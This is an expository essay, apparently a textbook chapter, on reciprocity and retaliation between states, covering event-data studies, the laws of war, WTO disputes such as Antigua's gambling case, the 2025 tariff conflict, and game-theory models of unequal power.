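A longer future may encourage fighting even if nobody expects an outside shift in power. A state that wins today can avoid years of spending on arms to guard against the loser, and those savings matter more to a patient state. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) used a model of conflict to show that longer horizons can be harmful. McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested a related theory in the laboratory in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* and found that open conflict became more likely as the future grew more important.

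### When relative gains matter

The objection about relative gains that Gowa and Mearsheimer raise, and that Joseph Grieco put in an influential form in 1988, is closely related. Fearon thinks a partner's larger gain gives a state reason to refuse a profitable deal only if the partner could later use that gain to extract further concessions.

Suppose a deal is worth $10 billion to state A and $6 billion to state B. If A cannot use its extra $4 billion against B, B loses $6 billion by refusing. But if the extra money would raise A's chance of seizing territory worth $100 billion from B by 10 percentage points, B can expect to lose $10 billion later and should refuse. Robert Powell similarly argued in 1991 that a state's concern about another gaining more depends on whether force is a realistic option. Territory is one example of a gain that can be used this way, because it can add to a state's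 military strength later, as Fearon points out in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997).

The two states could also divide the gains equally, at $8 billion each, and leave the balance of power unchanged. Duncan Snidal noted that proponents of the relative-gains argument had not explained why states couldn't do this. Grieco replied that states sometimes do receive unequal gains, and that it was implausible to expect them to routinely bargain the problem away. Grieco's description seems right, but it suggests that the obstacle is partly the difficulty of bargaining.

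The trade studies that Mearsheimer cited, by Grieco and Michael Mastanduno, are weaker evidence than they appear. Mastanduno wrote that the immediate concern in American dealings with Japan was economic well-being, not military security. Unless governments also feared economic coercion, they were probably just trying to get a larger share of the gains. The objection is much stronger for rivals that might go to war with each other.

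### When a longer future helps and when it harms

A longer future clearly helps when states have already agreed on terms and each will remain able to retaliate, as when they decide whether to keep an existing tariff treaty. If they are still negotiating the terms, a longer future makes the eventual agreement more durable but may delay it, especially if the possible deals divide the gains very differently and states lose little by waiting. If one side will soon be much stronger, a longer future can make the other side fight before that happens.

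An expected shift in power can also shorten the period in which reciprocity works. Stephen Van Evera partly blamed the war of 1914 on a short shadow of the future, because many Europeans believed that war or peaceful changes in power would soon decide who controlled the continent. They therefore had little reason to protect their existing relationships. The prospect of many years under a stronger rival also gave a government that feared being on the losing side a reason to fight early.

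States can reduce bargaining delays by giving an agreement an end date, but they then have to negotiate again when it expires. The threat of exclusion can also reduce delays. During negotiations over the Single European Act, France and Germany raised the prospect of their own free trade area when talks with Britain stalled. Fearon adds that regimes can make bargaining easier by providing precedents for dividing gains and by making failure more embarrassing. But states have more reason to bargain hard over a regime's original rules if they expect it to last.

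A smaller shift in power makes peace easier for a declining state to accept. The more the states care about the future, the smaller the shift has to be for peace to last. In the oilfield example, the declining state starts with a 70 percent chance of winning a war. At a δ of 0.7, it would accept a peaceful division if that chance fell to no less than about 55 percent. At a δ of 0.9, it would choose war if the chance fell below about 66 percent. An end date on the agreement does not help the declining state, because it brings forward the renegotiation that the state fears.

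## Whether states answer in kind

The theory of reciprocity assumes that governments notice how others treat them and respond in kind. Political scientists have tested this since the 1960s by checking whether one rival's conduct followed the other's. Trade disputes also provide evidence, because tariff rates and dates are published.

### Turning news reports into data

Most of these tests start from news reports. A coder, or in later studies a computer program, records the date and type of each public act by one government towards another. The researcher then scores each act on a scale from violent conflict to close cooperation and adds up the scores for each day, week or month.

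The simplest test treats state A's conduct this week as depending on its own conduct last week and on state B's:

Aₜ = a + bAₜ₋₁ + cBₜ₋₁ + chance.

The number b measures inertia, a bureaucracy's tendency to keep doing what it did before. If c is positive, A reciprocates. If c is zero, A ignores B, and if c is negative, A does the opposite of what B did. Suppose b is 0.6 and c is 0.2, and B's score drops 10 points below its usual level for one week. A's score is down 2 points the next week, 1.2 the week after, and so on. These shortfalls add up to 2/(1 − 0.6), or 5 points, which is half of B's drop.

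Statisticians say that state B "Granger-causes" state A if A's conduct can be predicted better from both states' past conduct than from A's alone. The name is misleading because the test shows only that one thing came before another. Both states may have reacted to a third event, or A may have acted on what it expected B to do next. News reports also leave out secret acts.

A more basic difficulty is that when two states cooperate for years because each fears retaliation, neither defects, so researchers have no retaliation to observe. These tests can therefore show whether governments answer hostile and friendly acts in kind, but researchers can learn little from them about how often fear of retaliation deterred a hostile act.

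### The United States, the Soviet Union and China

In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman (1990) used three sets of event data to study relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to the late 1980s. Earlier work had mostly left China out. They found that each power tended to answer the others in kind, and that none became more cooperative after hostile treatment. Inertia also mattered a good deal. Their follow-up article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), described the powers' behaviour as a fairly stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity.

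The three relationships also affected one another. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon's (2010) review of this research, *Reciprocity in International Studies*, reports that when the United States got on better with Moscow and Beijing, those two became more hostile to each other. A friendly move towards one rival can look hostile to another, an effect that a model with only two players leaves out.

In 1990, however, Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward used similar data and found no short-term reciprocity among the same three powers. In their analysis, each pair of states had a normal level of hostility, and its relations drifted back to that level after a crisis. Crescenzi and colleagues reprint a tally of about twenty earlier studies, six of which found no reciprocity at all. The choice of time unit probably explains part of the disagreement. Weekly data suit a crisis such as the Cuban missile crisis,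 but a foreign ministry may take months to change an ordinary policy.

When researchers find reciprocity between states, it tends to be partial. Joshua Goldstein's 1995 study of the United States and China found weak responses and strong inertia, with each side returning less than it received. This falls far short of tit-for-tat but doesn't necessarily undermine the theory, because Goldstein also showed formally that when states care enough about the future, a partial response deters cheating nearly as well as a full one. Several studies also suggest that governments answer hostility more reliably than cooperation, which would make conflicts easier to start than to end.

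Goldstein and Freeman thought that relations among the three powers had improved despite repeated setbacks, and that a return to major hostility was unlikely. That forecast now looks wrong. Their data may well show that the three governments reciprocated, but reciprocity can sustain hostility as easily as cooperation. A 2001 study of the Middle East by Goldstein and others found that Israel and the Palestinians answered each other in kind, as did Iran and Iraq, without any lasting improvement in relations.

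### Bullying in Bosnia

In *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*, Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997) tested whether sides of very different strength answered each other in kind during the war in Bosnia from 1992 to 1995. They used software to code news reports into weekly series of conflict and cooperation among the Serb forces, the Bosnian government and outside powers.

They looked for reciprocity and for its inverse, which they call bullying. A bully becomes more cooperative when others treat it harshly, or more hostile when they treat it well, so c in the equation above is negative. After Serb forces attacked the Bosnian government, the outside powers reciprocated on its behalf by becoming more hostile to the Serb forces. The Serb forces fitted the bullying pattern, cooperating more with the Bosnian government after NATO punished them.

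The Serb forces did not answer in kind, but punishment affected their behaviour as the theory predicts. That punishment had to come from NATO, which was much stronger than the Serb forces, because the Bosnian government could not inflict enough of it alone. Most states that break a promise to a weak neighbour do not face punishment from such a powerful third party.

In *The Dynamics of Mass Killings*, Schneider, Bussmann and Ruhe later examined whether Serb and Bosniac (Bosnian Muslim) forces killed and injured civilians in response to each other. They counted the victims in each of 187 weeks. By their conservative estimate, Serb forces harmed or killed 21,458 Bosniac civilians, while Bosniac forces harmed or killed 1,683 Serbs.

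Bosniac violence against civilians rose after Serb violence, but Serb violence did not rise systematically after Bosniac violence. Schneider and colleagues think the Serb leadership had planned its ethnic cleansing centrally and in advance, so Bosniac actions had little effect on it. The Bosniac response was small. In one of their models, when Serb violence doubled, Bosniac violence was about 8 percent higher in the same week and 5 percent higher in the next. The number of battles predicted Bosniac violence much better than Serb violence did.

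The evidence that the Serb side did not retaliate is less clear than the summary suggests. In one test, past Bosniac violence helped predict Serb violence, although the estimated response was not clearly different from zero. The counts also leave out most of the abuse in Serb detention camps, because few reports gave specific dates for it.

The two Bosnia studies differ on outside pressure. Goldstein and Pevehouse found that Serb forces became more cooperative after NATO punished them. Schneider and colleagues later found that NATO attacks had no clear effect on the killing of civilians in the following week. Serb forces may have made concessions in negotiations or pulled back guns while continuing to attack civilians. The only outside influence that held up across the later study's tests was agreement between the Serbs and Russia, a friendly power, which was associated with fewer Bosniac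 victims. Schneider and colleagues grant that the bombing campaign after the Srebrenica massacre of July 1995 ended the war.

### The laws of war

The laws of war limit how armies fight, and the two sides have to enforce them on each other. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) examined compliance with these rules in twentieth-century wars. He argues that treaties work when they make clear what both sides have accepted, so that each knows what to retaliate against.

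*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) gives the fuller version of the analysis. It rates each side's conduct in each war on a four-step scale, covering issues from poison gas to the treatment of prisoners. In the 947 cases with direct evidence, the record was as follows.

| Level of compliance | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| **Full (no reported violations)** | 41 percent |
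| **High (minor or infrequent violations)** | 32 percent |
| **Low (frequent major violations, but some respect for the rule)** | 21 percent |
| **None** | 6 percent |

Enemies tended to behave alike. The two sides had the same rating in just over half of the comparisons, and their ratings were at most one step apart in more than 90 percent. A simple comparison exaggerates reciprocity because each side's conduct affects the other's, but the pattern remained after a statistical correction for this. Responses were between 28 and 162 percent stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty than in other cases.

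Morrow's work is probably the best evidence that states enforce rules on each other by retaliating, though he stresses that they do not play tit-for-tat. If one side went from full compliance to none, a drop of three steps, its enemy's compliance would typically fall by about one. He also cannot tell how often fear of retaliation kept both sides within the rules, because self-restraint would lead to the same behavior.

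Compliance depended at least as much on the kind of rule as on the enemy's conduct. It was best for the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst for those on the treatment of civilians. Soldiers can use gas only if their commanders supply it, so its use is a decision by the state and the enemy can treat it as one. Civilians, however, usually cannot retaliate, and any armed soldier can kill one against orders. The other side may be unable to tell whether such a killing was one soldier's crime or a change of policy.

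Relative power had surprisingly little effect on compliance. Stronger states complied somewhat less when they had not ratified the treaty, but this difference almost disappeared when both sides had ratified it. Even a losing army can retaliate until late in the war by mistreating the prisoners it holds, while a small country may have no comparable means of retaliation in trade.

### How the World Trade Organization authorizes retaliation

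World Trade Organization (WTO) rules turn retaliation into a legal procedure. A government with a complaint first asks for talks and then for a panel to judge the case, and either side can appeal. A government that loses gets time to change its laws. If it doesn't change them, the winner may ask for permission to suspend some of its own obligations towards the loser, usually by raising tariffs. Arbitrators settle any dispute about the amount, which must match the harm the violation causes.

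The winner of a WTO dispute should retaliate in the same sector if it can. If that would be ineffective, it may "cross-retaliate" under a different agreement, for example by ignoring the loser's patents and copyrights.

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country that had about 70,000 people at the time, used this procedure against the United States. Its online gambling industry employed 1,900 people in 2001, and American prosecutors were bringing criminal cases against people who ran such businesses. In March 2003, Antigua complained that the United States was breaking a promise to open its market to these services. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled largely in Antigua's favour in April 2005, and in March 2007 a further panel found that the United States had not complied, according to the US Trade Representative's record of the case, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting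 Services*.

Antigua then had to find a way to retaliate. Wohl (2009), in *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute*, notes that about 49 percent of its imports came from the United States, but these made up less than 0.02 percent of American exports. Tariffs would have raised prices for Antiguans with little effect on American exporters, so Antigua asked to suspend American intellectual property rights.

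Antigua claimed $3.443 billion a year, nearly three times the size of its economy, while the United States put the damage at $500,000. ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* explains that two of the three arbitrators counted only betting on horse races, because the United States had lost its defence over a law that let American firms take such bets online. They set the figure at $21 million in December 2007.

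Even this was hard to use. Wohl calculates that every Antiguan would have had to spend about another $300 for the country to sell $21 million of unlicensed films, music and software at home. Other countries would still have had to respect American rights in anything Antigua exported. Retaliation might have frightened off foreign investors, and American law allowed Washington to withdraw Antigua's trade preferences if Antigua ignored American intellectual property. Even the full $21 million was less than 0.04 percent of what American firms earned from foreign licences in 2005.

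The United States withdrew its promise on gambling, which WTO rules allow if a country compensates the countries affected. It reached settlements with the European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia, but not with Antigua.

On 28 January 2013, the WTO gave Antigua final authorization to impose sanctions on the United States in their gambling dispute (Raja, *DSB authorizes Antigua sanctions in US gambling dispute*). More than a year later, Antigua had not used the authorization, according to IP-Watch's *Antigua Questions Efficacy of WTO Dispute System Over IP-Related Case* (2014). The Jamaica Observer (2025) reported that Antigua had received no payment by January 2025, and that an adviser to its prime minister had told a radio station that a settlement might take another generation. American officials say they made repeated offers and that Antigua's demands were extreme. Antigua's ambassador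 replied that none of the offers came to even 1 percent of the damage.

Ecuador did better in a dispute with the European Union over bananas. The WTO allowed it to suspend $202 million a year in intellectual property rights. European makers of spirits immediately began lobbying for a settlement, and in 2001 Ecuador got many of its main demands without suspending anything. A threat aimed at a well-organized industry can evidently work even from a small economy. But Ecuador had help from the United States, which was fighting the same banana rules and had already imposed sanctions on European goods.

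One study that Wohl cites found that rich countries won full concessions in 74 percent of their WTO complaints and developing countries in 50 percent. Two likely reasons are that poorer countries have less power to retaliate and fewer trade lawyers.

### The tariff conflict of 2025 and 2026

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country. He called them "reciprocal", although his administration had calculated the higher rates from trade deficits, not from other countries' tariffs. China's rate was 34 percent, on top of the 20 percent he had imposed earlier that year over fentanyl.

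China responded tit for tat, announcing its own 34 percent tariff two days later and then matching each American increase until the new tariffs reached 125 percent on both sides. Including the fentanyl tariff, the American rate on Chinese goods was 145 percent. China also began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and wind turbines. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Within weeks some carmakers outside China were running short of magnets, and Ford shut one of its American plants for a week in May.

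On 12 May, after talks in Geneva, both governments cancelled 91 of the 125 percentage points of tariffs, kept 10 and suspended the other 24. China extended its suspension in November 2026.

The truce nearly collapsed twice. In the spring, the United States complained that China was holding back rare-earth licences, and China complained about new American limits on chips. At the end of September, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. China answered on 9 October with much wider controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and each side suspended its latest measures for a year. The United States also halved the fentanyl tariff.

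Most other governments chose not to retaliate. On 9 April 2025, Trump suspended the higher rates for them for 90 days and gave their restraint as a reason, though a sharp fall in US government bond prices had probably also alarmed the White House. The table compares five partners in 2025.

| Partner | Response | American tariff at its highest or as threatened | Rate after the 2025 deals |
|---|---|---|---|
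| **China** | Matching tariffs, rare-earth controls | 145 percent | 20 percent, on top of older tariffs |
| **European Union** | Prepared tariffs on €93 billion of goods but suspended them | 30 percent | 15 percent on most goods |
| **Japan** | None | 25 percent | 15 percent on most goods |
| **United Kingdom** | None | 10 percent | 10 percent on most goods |
| **Canada** | Tariffs from March 2025, mostly withdrawn in September | 35 percent | 35 percent, with most goods exempt under the North American trade agreement |

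Retaliation did not get China a lower tariff than Europe or Japan got. Their rates include ordinary duties, while China's 20 percent came on top of tariffs left over from Trump's first term. China's retaliation did get the United States to undo its escalation and suspend export restrictions it had justified on national security grounds. The governments that did not retaliate avoided a costly fight but made one-sided concessions. The European Union agreed to drop its tariffs on American industrial goods while its own exports faced a 15 percent tariff, and Japan promised $550 billion of investment in the United States.

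Canada's experience was the strongest case against retaliation. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, which sends less than a fifth of its own to Canada. Washington raised its tariff rate for Canada from 25 to 35 percent in August 2025, citing Canada's retaliation as one reason. Canada withdrew most of its counter-tariffs a month later.

We can't compare these outcomes over a longer period, because in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind these tariffs did not authorize them. The ruling applied equally to all the targeted countries, whether or not they had retaliated. The US government then used other laws to impose tariffs.

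### How much unequal power explains

Weaker states seem to hold back more often. In a 1994 study of military threats, summarized by Crescenzi and colleagues, Paul Hensel and Paul Diehl found that a threatened state was less likely to respond with a military threat or force if it was much weaker than its opponent. But weaker sides sometimes retaliate, as the Bosniac forces did against a stronger enemy and Canada did against a far larger economy. Neither retaliation clearly led the stronger side to restrain itself, which is a more serious problem for the theory than a failure to retaliate.

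The size of a state's economy is a poor guide to how much harm its retaliation can do. The European Union's economy is much larger than Canada's, yet it retaliated less. Its members disagreed about how much risk to take, and they relied on the United States for weapons and for support to Ukraine. China sells far more to the United States than it buys, so it had fewer imports to tax and would have lost a contest fought only with tariffs. Its control over rare earths mattered more, because American factories could not replace the Chinese supply within months. That advantage may not last, since the 2025 shortages gave the United States and its allies a strong reason to build their own mines and refineries.

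## Reciprocity between unequal parties

Most of the calculations so far gave both states the same payoffs, so one threshold for δ covered both. Equal payoffs don't fit a dispute like the one between Antigua and the United States, where Antigua's retaliation could hardly hurt the United States. A strong state can lose almost nothing by cheating a weaker partner, but that depends on more than the partner's weakness.

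### Each side has its own threshold

Grim trigger deters a state from cheating if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), and each state has to meet this condition with its own payoffs. For the strong state, P is what it earns once the weak state has stopped cooperating. If the weak state can do little harm, P is close to R. The table varies only the strong state's P, with T fixed at 5 and R at 3.

| Strong state's P | Loss per round of retaliation (R − P) | Lowest δ that deters cheating |
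|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0.50 |
| **2** | 1 | 0.67 |
| **2.8** | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| **3** | 0 | None |

In every row, the strong state gains 2 points in the first round by cheating. When P is 2.8, the weak state's retaliation takes back only 0.2 points a round, so cancelling that gain would take ten rounds even if the strong state did not discount the future. When P is 3, the formula requires a δ of 1, which no state has. When P is above 3, the strong state prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and the two are in Deadlock.

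The weak state's threshold falls. If a breakdown would ruin it, leaving it with a P of only 0.2, it will keep the agreement at any δ above about 0.42. This makes it a reliable partner but does not restrain the strong state. A government with a δ of 0.76 would keep an agreement with a state that could push its P down to 2, but would break one with a state that could push its P down only to 2.8.

### What makes defection costless

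A weak state can respond to cheating by doing harm or by withholding something. A strong state loses nothing by cheating it if nobody else will punish the cheating and the weak state either cannot hurt it in these ways or would not dare to. These conditions fail for different reasons, though they are easy to confuse.

Retaliatory tariffs by Antigua would barely have hurt American exporters. But a state that looks weak by one measure may still have something its opponent needs, as China did with its rare earths.

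A weak state may also decide not to hurt the strong one even when it can. Suppose the strong state has the standard payoffs, but the weak state gets 1 point a round if it submits to cheating and 0 if it fights back. Submitting is better in any single round, and a strong state that expects submission can collect 5 points a round indefinitely. Fighting back makes sense for the weak state only if it expects the strong state to return to cooperation, worth 3 points a round, soon enough. At a δ of 0.9, the weak state should hold out for up to ten rounds. If it thinks the strong state can last longer than that, it should give in immediately.

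Cooperation can itself create this weakness. *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation* (Urpelainen 2012) describes states whose industries adapt so thoroughly to an agreement that the states come to depend on it. Suppose a trade agreement makes a small country 10 points a year better off than it would be without one. Once its factories have converted to serve the larger partner's market, losing the agreement would leave it 20 points a year below where it started. The larger partner can then demand concessions worth almost 30 points a year, and the small country will still prefer making them to losing the agreement.

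Canadian opponents of the 1988 free trade agreement with the United States feared that it would expose Canada to American pressure. One warned that after Canadian industry had adapted to the agreement, Washington could extract concessions by threatening to cancel it. Urpelainen notes that Canada nevertheless made most of the concessions in the negotiations. A country that can sell the same goods elsewhere is safer from such threats.

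The remaining condition involves states outside the dispute, which may punish the strong state now for cheating, or the strong state may later face a rival that remembers how it behaved. Even a state far stronger than each of its partners can lose a good deal if they all act against it.

### When the strong side gains less from cooperating

Power can also lower the value of the agreement to the stronger side. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) defines power as the ability to give a partner larger benefits. In its model, each side can give up an amount c in each round to help the other. The strong side's help is worth (1 + α)b and the weak side's is worth (1 − α)b, where b is the benefit when the sides are equal and α measures the inequality between them. The strong side therefore provides more benefit than it receives,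 much as a large country does when it opens its market in exchange for access to a small one.

If both sides play tit-for-tat, the strong side earns (1 − α)b − c in every round. If it cheats and keeps cheating, it receives (1 − α)b once and nothing afterwards. Complying is at least as good if

((1 − α)b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − α)b,

which simplifies to

δ ≥ c/((1 − α)b).

Here δ is only the probability of another round, because the model assumes the players aren't impatient. The condition is the standard (T − R)/(T − P) with the strong side's payoffs, where T = (1 − α)b, R = T − c, and P = 0. With b = 3 and c = 1, the thresholds are as follows.

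| Inequality (α) | Benefit the strong side receives | Strong side's threshold | Weak side's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **1/2** | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| **2/3** | 1 | 1 (out of reach) | 0.20 |

When α is 2/3, the strong side receives exactly as much from the weak side's help as it gives up by helping in return, so cooperating leaves it no better off. The two sides together still gain 4 points a round, all of which go to the weak side.

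This suggests a remedy that the model leaves out. If the weak side gave the strong side 1 point a round as part of the deal, the strong side's threshold would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the weak side's would rise only from 0.2 to 0.4. Unequal power may therefore change the terms of cooperation before ending it. The investment Japan promised the United States in its tariff deal looks like such a payment.

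The strong side must also be more confident that its partner will reciprocate. When δ is 0.9, a party facing an equal is better off starting with cooperation if at least 6 percent of potential partners play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. For the strong side, when α is one half, that share must be at least 22 percent.

Colnaghi and colleagues also simulated populations in which the same individual is sometimes the stronger party and sometimes the weaker. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players almost always ended up either reciprocating with everyone or defecting against everyone. In a version of Chicken, when repeated meetings were fairly unlikely, a strategy spread in which players cooperated with equals and stronger partners but defected against weaker ones. The weaker players put up with this partly because they would be the stronger party on another occasion, which Antigua can't expect.

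The model's results depend on its definition of power. Some experimenters have instead given one player a more effective punishment, which increased cooperation when players could choose how much to contribute but not when they could only cooperate or defect. In other experiments, which fit the model better, players with less to gain from cooperation were more tempted to defect, and those with more to gain were less likely to retaliate when their partner defected. This reluctance to retaliate weakens reciprocity, because the side that most needs a deterrent is less willing to use it.

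### Unequal wealth in a common project

Rich and poor states often contribute to the same goal, such as limiting climate change, instead of exchanging favours. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) models this as a public goods game. Each player receives an endowment e every round and decides how much of it to contribute. The game multiplies each contribution by that player's productivity, r, and divides the total equally among all n players. Each r is larger than 1 but smaller than n, so every contribution increases the group's total payoff but returns less to the contributor than they gave.

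Full cooperation, in which everyone always contributes everything, can be an equilibrium only if each player i satisfies

(δ/n) × (sum of rⱼeⱼ over all the other players) ≥ (1 − rᵢ/n)eᵢ.

The left-hand side is what the player would lose in the next round if the others stopped contributing, weighted by δ, and the right-hand side is what the player saves now by contributing nothing.

Take two players who both have a productivity of 1.6. For every token a player withholds, it keeps 1 and gives up its 0.8 share of the return, a gain of 0.2. For every token the other player then withholds, it loses 0.8. The condition for the richer player becomes

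0.8δ × (poorer player's endowment) ≥ 0.2 × (richer player's endowment),

so the richer player can have at most 4δ times as much as the poorer one. Even if δ is almost 1, the limit is a ratio of four to one. Once one side holds more than 80 percent of the total, full cooperation is impossible however much the players value the future.

| Richer player's share of the total | Lowest δ for full cooperation |
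|---|---|
| **50 percent** | 0.25 |
| **60 percent** | 0.38 |
| **75 percent** | 0.75 |
| **80 percent** | 1 (out of reach) |

Partial cooperation is still possible beyond this point. By the same reasoning, the poorer player can get the richer one to contribute up to 4δ times as much as the poorer player does. If the split is 90 tokens to 10 and δ is close to 1, the richer player might contribute nearly 40 of its 90. The poorer player's leverage is therefore proportional to what it can withhold.

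Moderate inequality can, however, make cooperation easier if the richer player is also the more productive one. Suppose one player has a productivity of 1.9 and the other 1.3. With equal endowments, the less productive player is more tempted to cheat, because it gets back only 0.65 of each token it contributes. Shifting some of its endowment to the other player reduces what it saves by cheating and increases what it loses if the other stops contributing. Cooperation is easiest when the more productive player has about 69 percent of the total endowment, which lowers the required δ from 0.37 to 0.17.

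Hauser and colleagues tested this on 436 people recruited online, who played in pairs. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, with a 50 percent chance of continuing after the 20th and each later round. The surplus in the table is how much the pair earned beyond its endowments. The last column applies the condition above to each treatment.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Share contributed | Surplus | Lowest δ for full cooperation |
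|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full equality** | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 72.2% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| **Unequal endowments** | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 49.0% | 29.4% | 0.75 |
| **Unequal productivities** | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 72.8% | 43.8% | 0.37 |
| **Aligned inequality** | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 73.5% | 55.1% | 0.23 |
| **Misaligned inequality** | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | 45.5% | 23.1% | None |

Contributions were high in the three treatments with a low threshold and much lower in the other two. When the richer player was also less productive, no δ could have sustained full cooperation. In 86 percent of rounds, the poorer player in those pairs contributed at least as large a share of their endowment as their partner had in the previous round. The richer player did so in only 45 percent. The richer player often gave the same number of tokens as the poorer player, which was a third as much relative to endowment.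 The richer player earned 79.5 tokens a round and the poorer player 43.5.

*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) repeated the five treatments in person with 550 people and again found the largest surplus under aligned inequality. When the group instead received a fixed reward only if contributions reached a threshold, unequal endowments reduced success whether or not the richer player was the more productive. A pair could reach the threshold in many ways, and the two players could disagree about whether fairness meant contributing equal amounts or equal shares of their endowments. This is Fearon's bargaining problem again, and a climate target or an arms ceiling may resemble the threshold game more closely than the original game.

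The rich seem to contribute less as inequality grows. In *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, Suchon and Théroude (2025) found that the rich contributed a declining share of their endowments, while the share from the poor did not change significantly.

These games still protect the weaker player in ways that international politics may not. Both players receive their endowments every round, and the richer player cannot take the poorer one's tokens. Hübner (2025), in *Reciprocity and inequality in social dilemmas*, considers such models highly relevant to sovereign states, which differ by orders of magnitude in resources. The models are probably a good guide to climate policy but a poor one to relations in which the stronger side could seize what it wants.

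### Hume on those who cannot resist

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a chapter of his 1751 book on morals, considers a case in which one side has no leverage. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak in body and mind to make us suffer for mistreating them. He thinks that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no property that we were obliged to respect.

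Hume's argument rests on his view that justice exists only because it is useful. If everyone had unlimited goods, or cared for others as much as for themselves, nobody would have invented property. In a famine, or among ruffians who respect no rules, a person would set justice aside to survive. For the same reason, Hume thinks a civilized nation must stop observing the laws of war towards an enemy that observes none. Rules of justice restrain people whose interests conflict and who can each make trouble for the other. If one side can make no trouble, the stronger side has no use for the restraint, and only "our compassion and kindness" limit what it does.

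Hume says animals are plainly in this position. Europeans were tempted to imagine that they stood in the same relation to Native Americans, and threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Men in many countries had reduced women to something like slavery, but Hume thought women could commonly break up the men's alliance against them and share in the rights of society. Limongi, in *Asymmetries of power and frontiers of justice in Hume's philosophy*, reads all three as cases in which unequal power makes justice impossible or difficult. In the last case, the weaker party succeeds by dividing the stronger one, a form of leverage we would overlook if we only compared their strength.

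The philosopher Brian Barry, in *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), accepts this as an account of when moral rules actually restrain people but rejects it as an account of what justice requires. He finds that it explains a great deal, including the killing and enslavement of defeated enemies, the near-extermination of native peoples in North America and Australia, and the human treatment of animals. But he distinguishes an agreement that benefits both sides from a rule that an impartial person could accept, and he argues that a creature's inability to retaliate is no reason to ignore its suffering. Hope (2010), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, defends Hume against Barry and denies that Hume reduced justice to mutual advantage.

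Annette Baier raises a different difficulty in *Hume on Resentment*. Hume's creatures are intelligent enough to obey orders, give up possessions and resent their position, so they have something close to a social life with their masters. Hume seems to assume that the rules will not cover creatures who took no part in making them. But people who make rules among themselves can extend the protection to outsiders, as legislatures do when they pass laws against cruelty to animals.

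Barry's distinction is more useful for predicting what a strong state will do than the dispute over what Hume meant, because a state may owe justice to a weak neighbour and still not deliver it. The colonial record gives little reason to rely on kindness, which by Hume's own account failed along with justice. But kindness has sometimes been powerful. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2 percent of national income a year for sixty years. The enslaved people it helped could not have repaid or punished Britain, so reciprocity with them can't explain the effort.

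### Coalitions and reputation

Weak states can restore reciprocity by acting together. Suppose a strong state has separate agreements with ten weak ones, and any one of them could cost it only 0.2 points a round by retaliating. Cheating one of them gains 2 points. If m states retaliate, the strong state loses 0.2m points in every later round, and the condition for deterring it becomes

δ ≥ 2/(2 + 0.2m).

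Cooperation requires a δ of 0.91 when one state retaliates alone, 0.67 when five retaliate together, and only 0.5 when all ten do, the same as if the strong state faced an equal. Group retaliation is still reciprocity. It does not help states whose retaliation does the strong state no harm, unless together they can do something that none could do alone, such as closing off every alternative supplier.

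Retaliation is expensive, so each member of a coalition would prefer to leave it to the others. The strong state can also settle with members one at a time. In 2025, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan each made a separate tariff deal with the United States, which left each of them little reason to retaliate on behalf of the others.

Joint pressure may have worked better the following January, when President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark. Denmark alone could have threatened very little in return, but the European Union discussed retaliating, share prices fell, and Trump dropped the threat within a week. He credited a framework agreement with NATO's secretary general, so it is hard to tell how much the prospect of retaliation mattered.

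Third parties can also punish a cheating state without joining the dispute, by refusing to trust it in their own dealings. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity. Hübner compares it to money, because a good reputation earned with one partner can be spent with another. The cheating state's calculation is the same as when it faces a coalition, except that its loss comes from worse terms with other states.

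Reputation protects a weak state only if outsiders expect the strong state to treat them as it treated the weak one. They may instead conclude that it cheats states that cannot retaliate and keeps its word to those that can. In the gambling dispute, the United States settled with larger trading partners but not with Antigua. A large trading partner could reasonably have found that record reassuring. Other small states could take it as a warning, but their distrust would harm the United States least.

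### Dependence on what the weak produce

A ruler who lives off his subjects' work has a reason not to ruin them. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Mancur Olson, 1993) compares roving bandits, who steal everything and move on, with a stationary bandit, who controls a territory and regularly taxes it. The stationary bandit takes less at a time because people who expect to lose everything produce nothing. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but suppressed other bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to roving bandits.

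Suppose a territory would produce 100 units a year without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by one unit. A tax of 40 percent brings in 24 units (40 percent of 60), and so does a tax of 60 percent (60 percent of 40). The ruler collects the most at 50 percent, when output is 50 units and the ruler and the people get 25 each.

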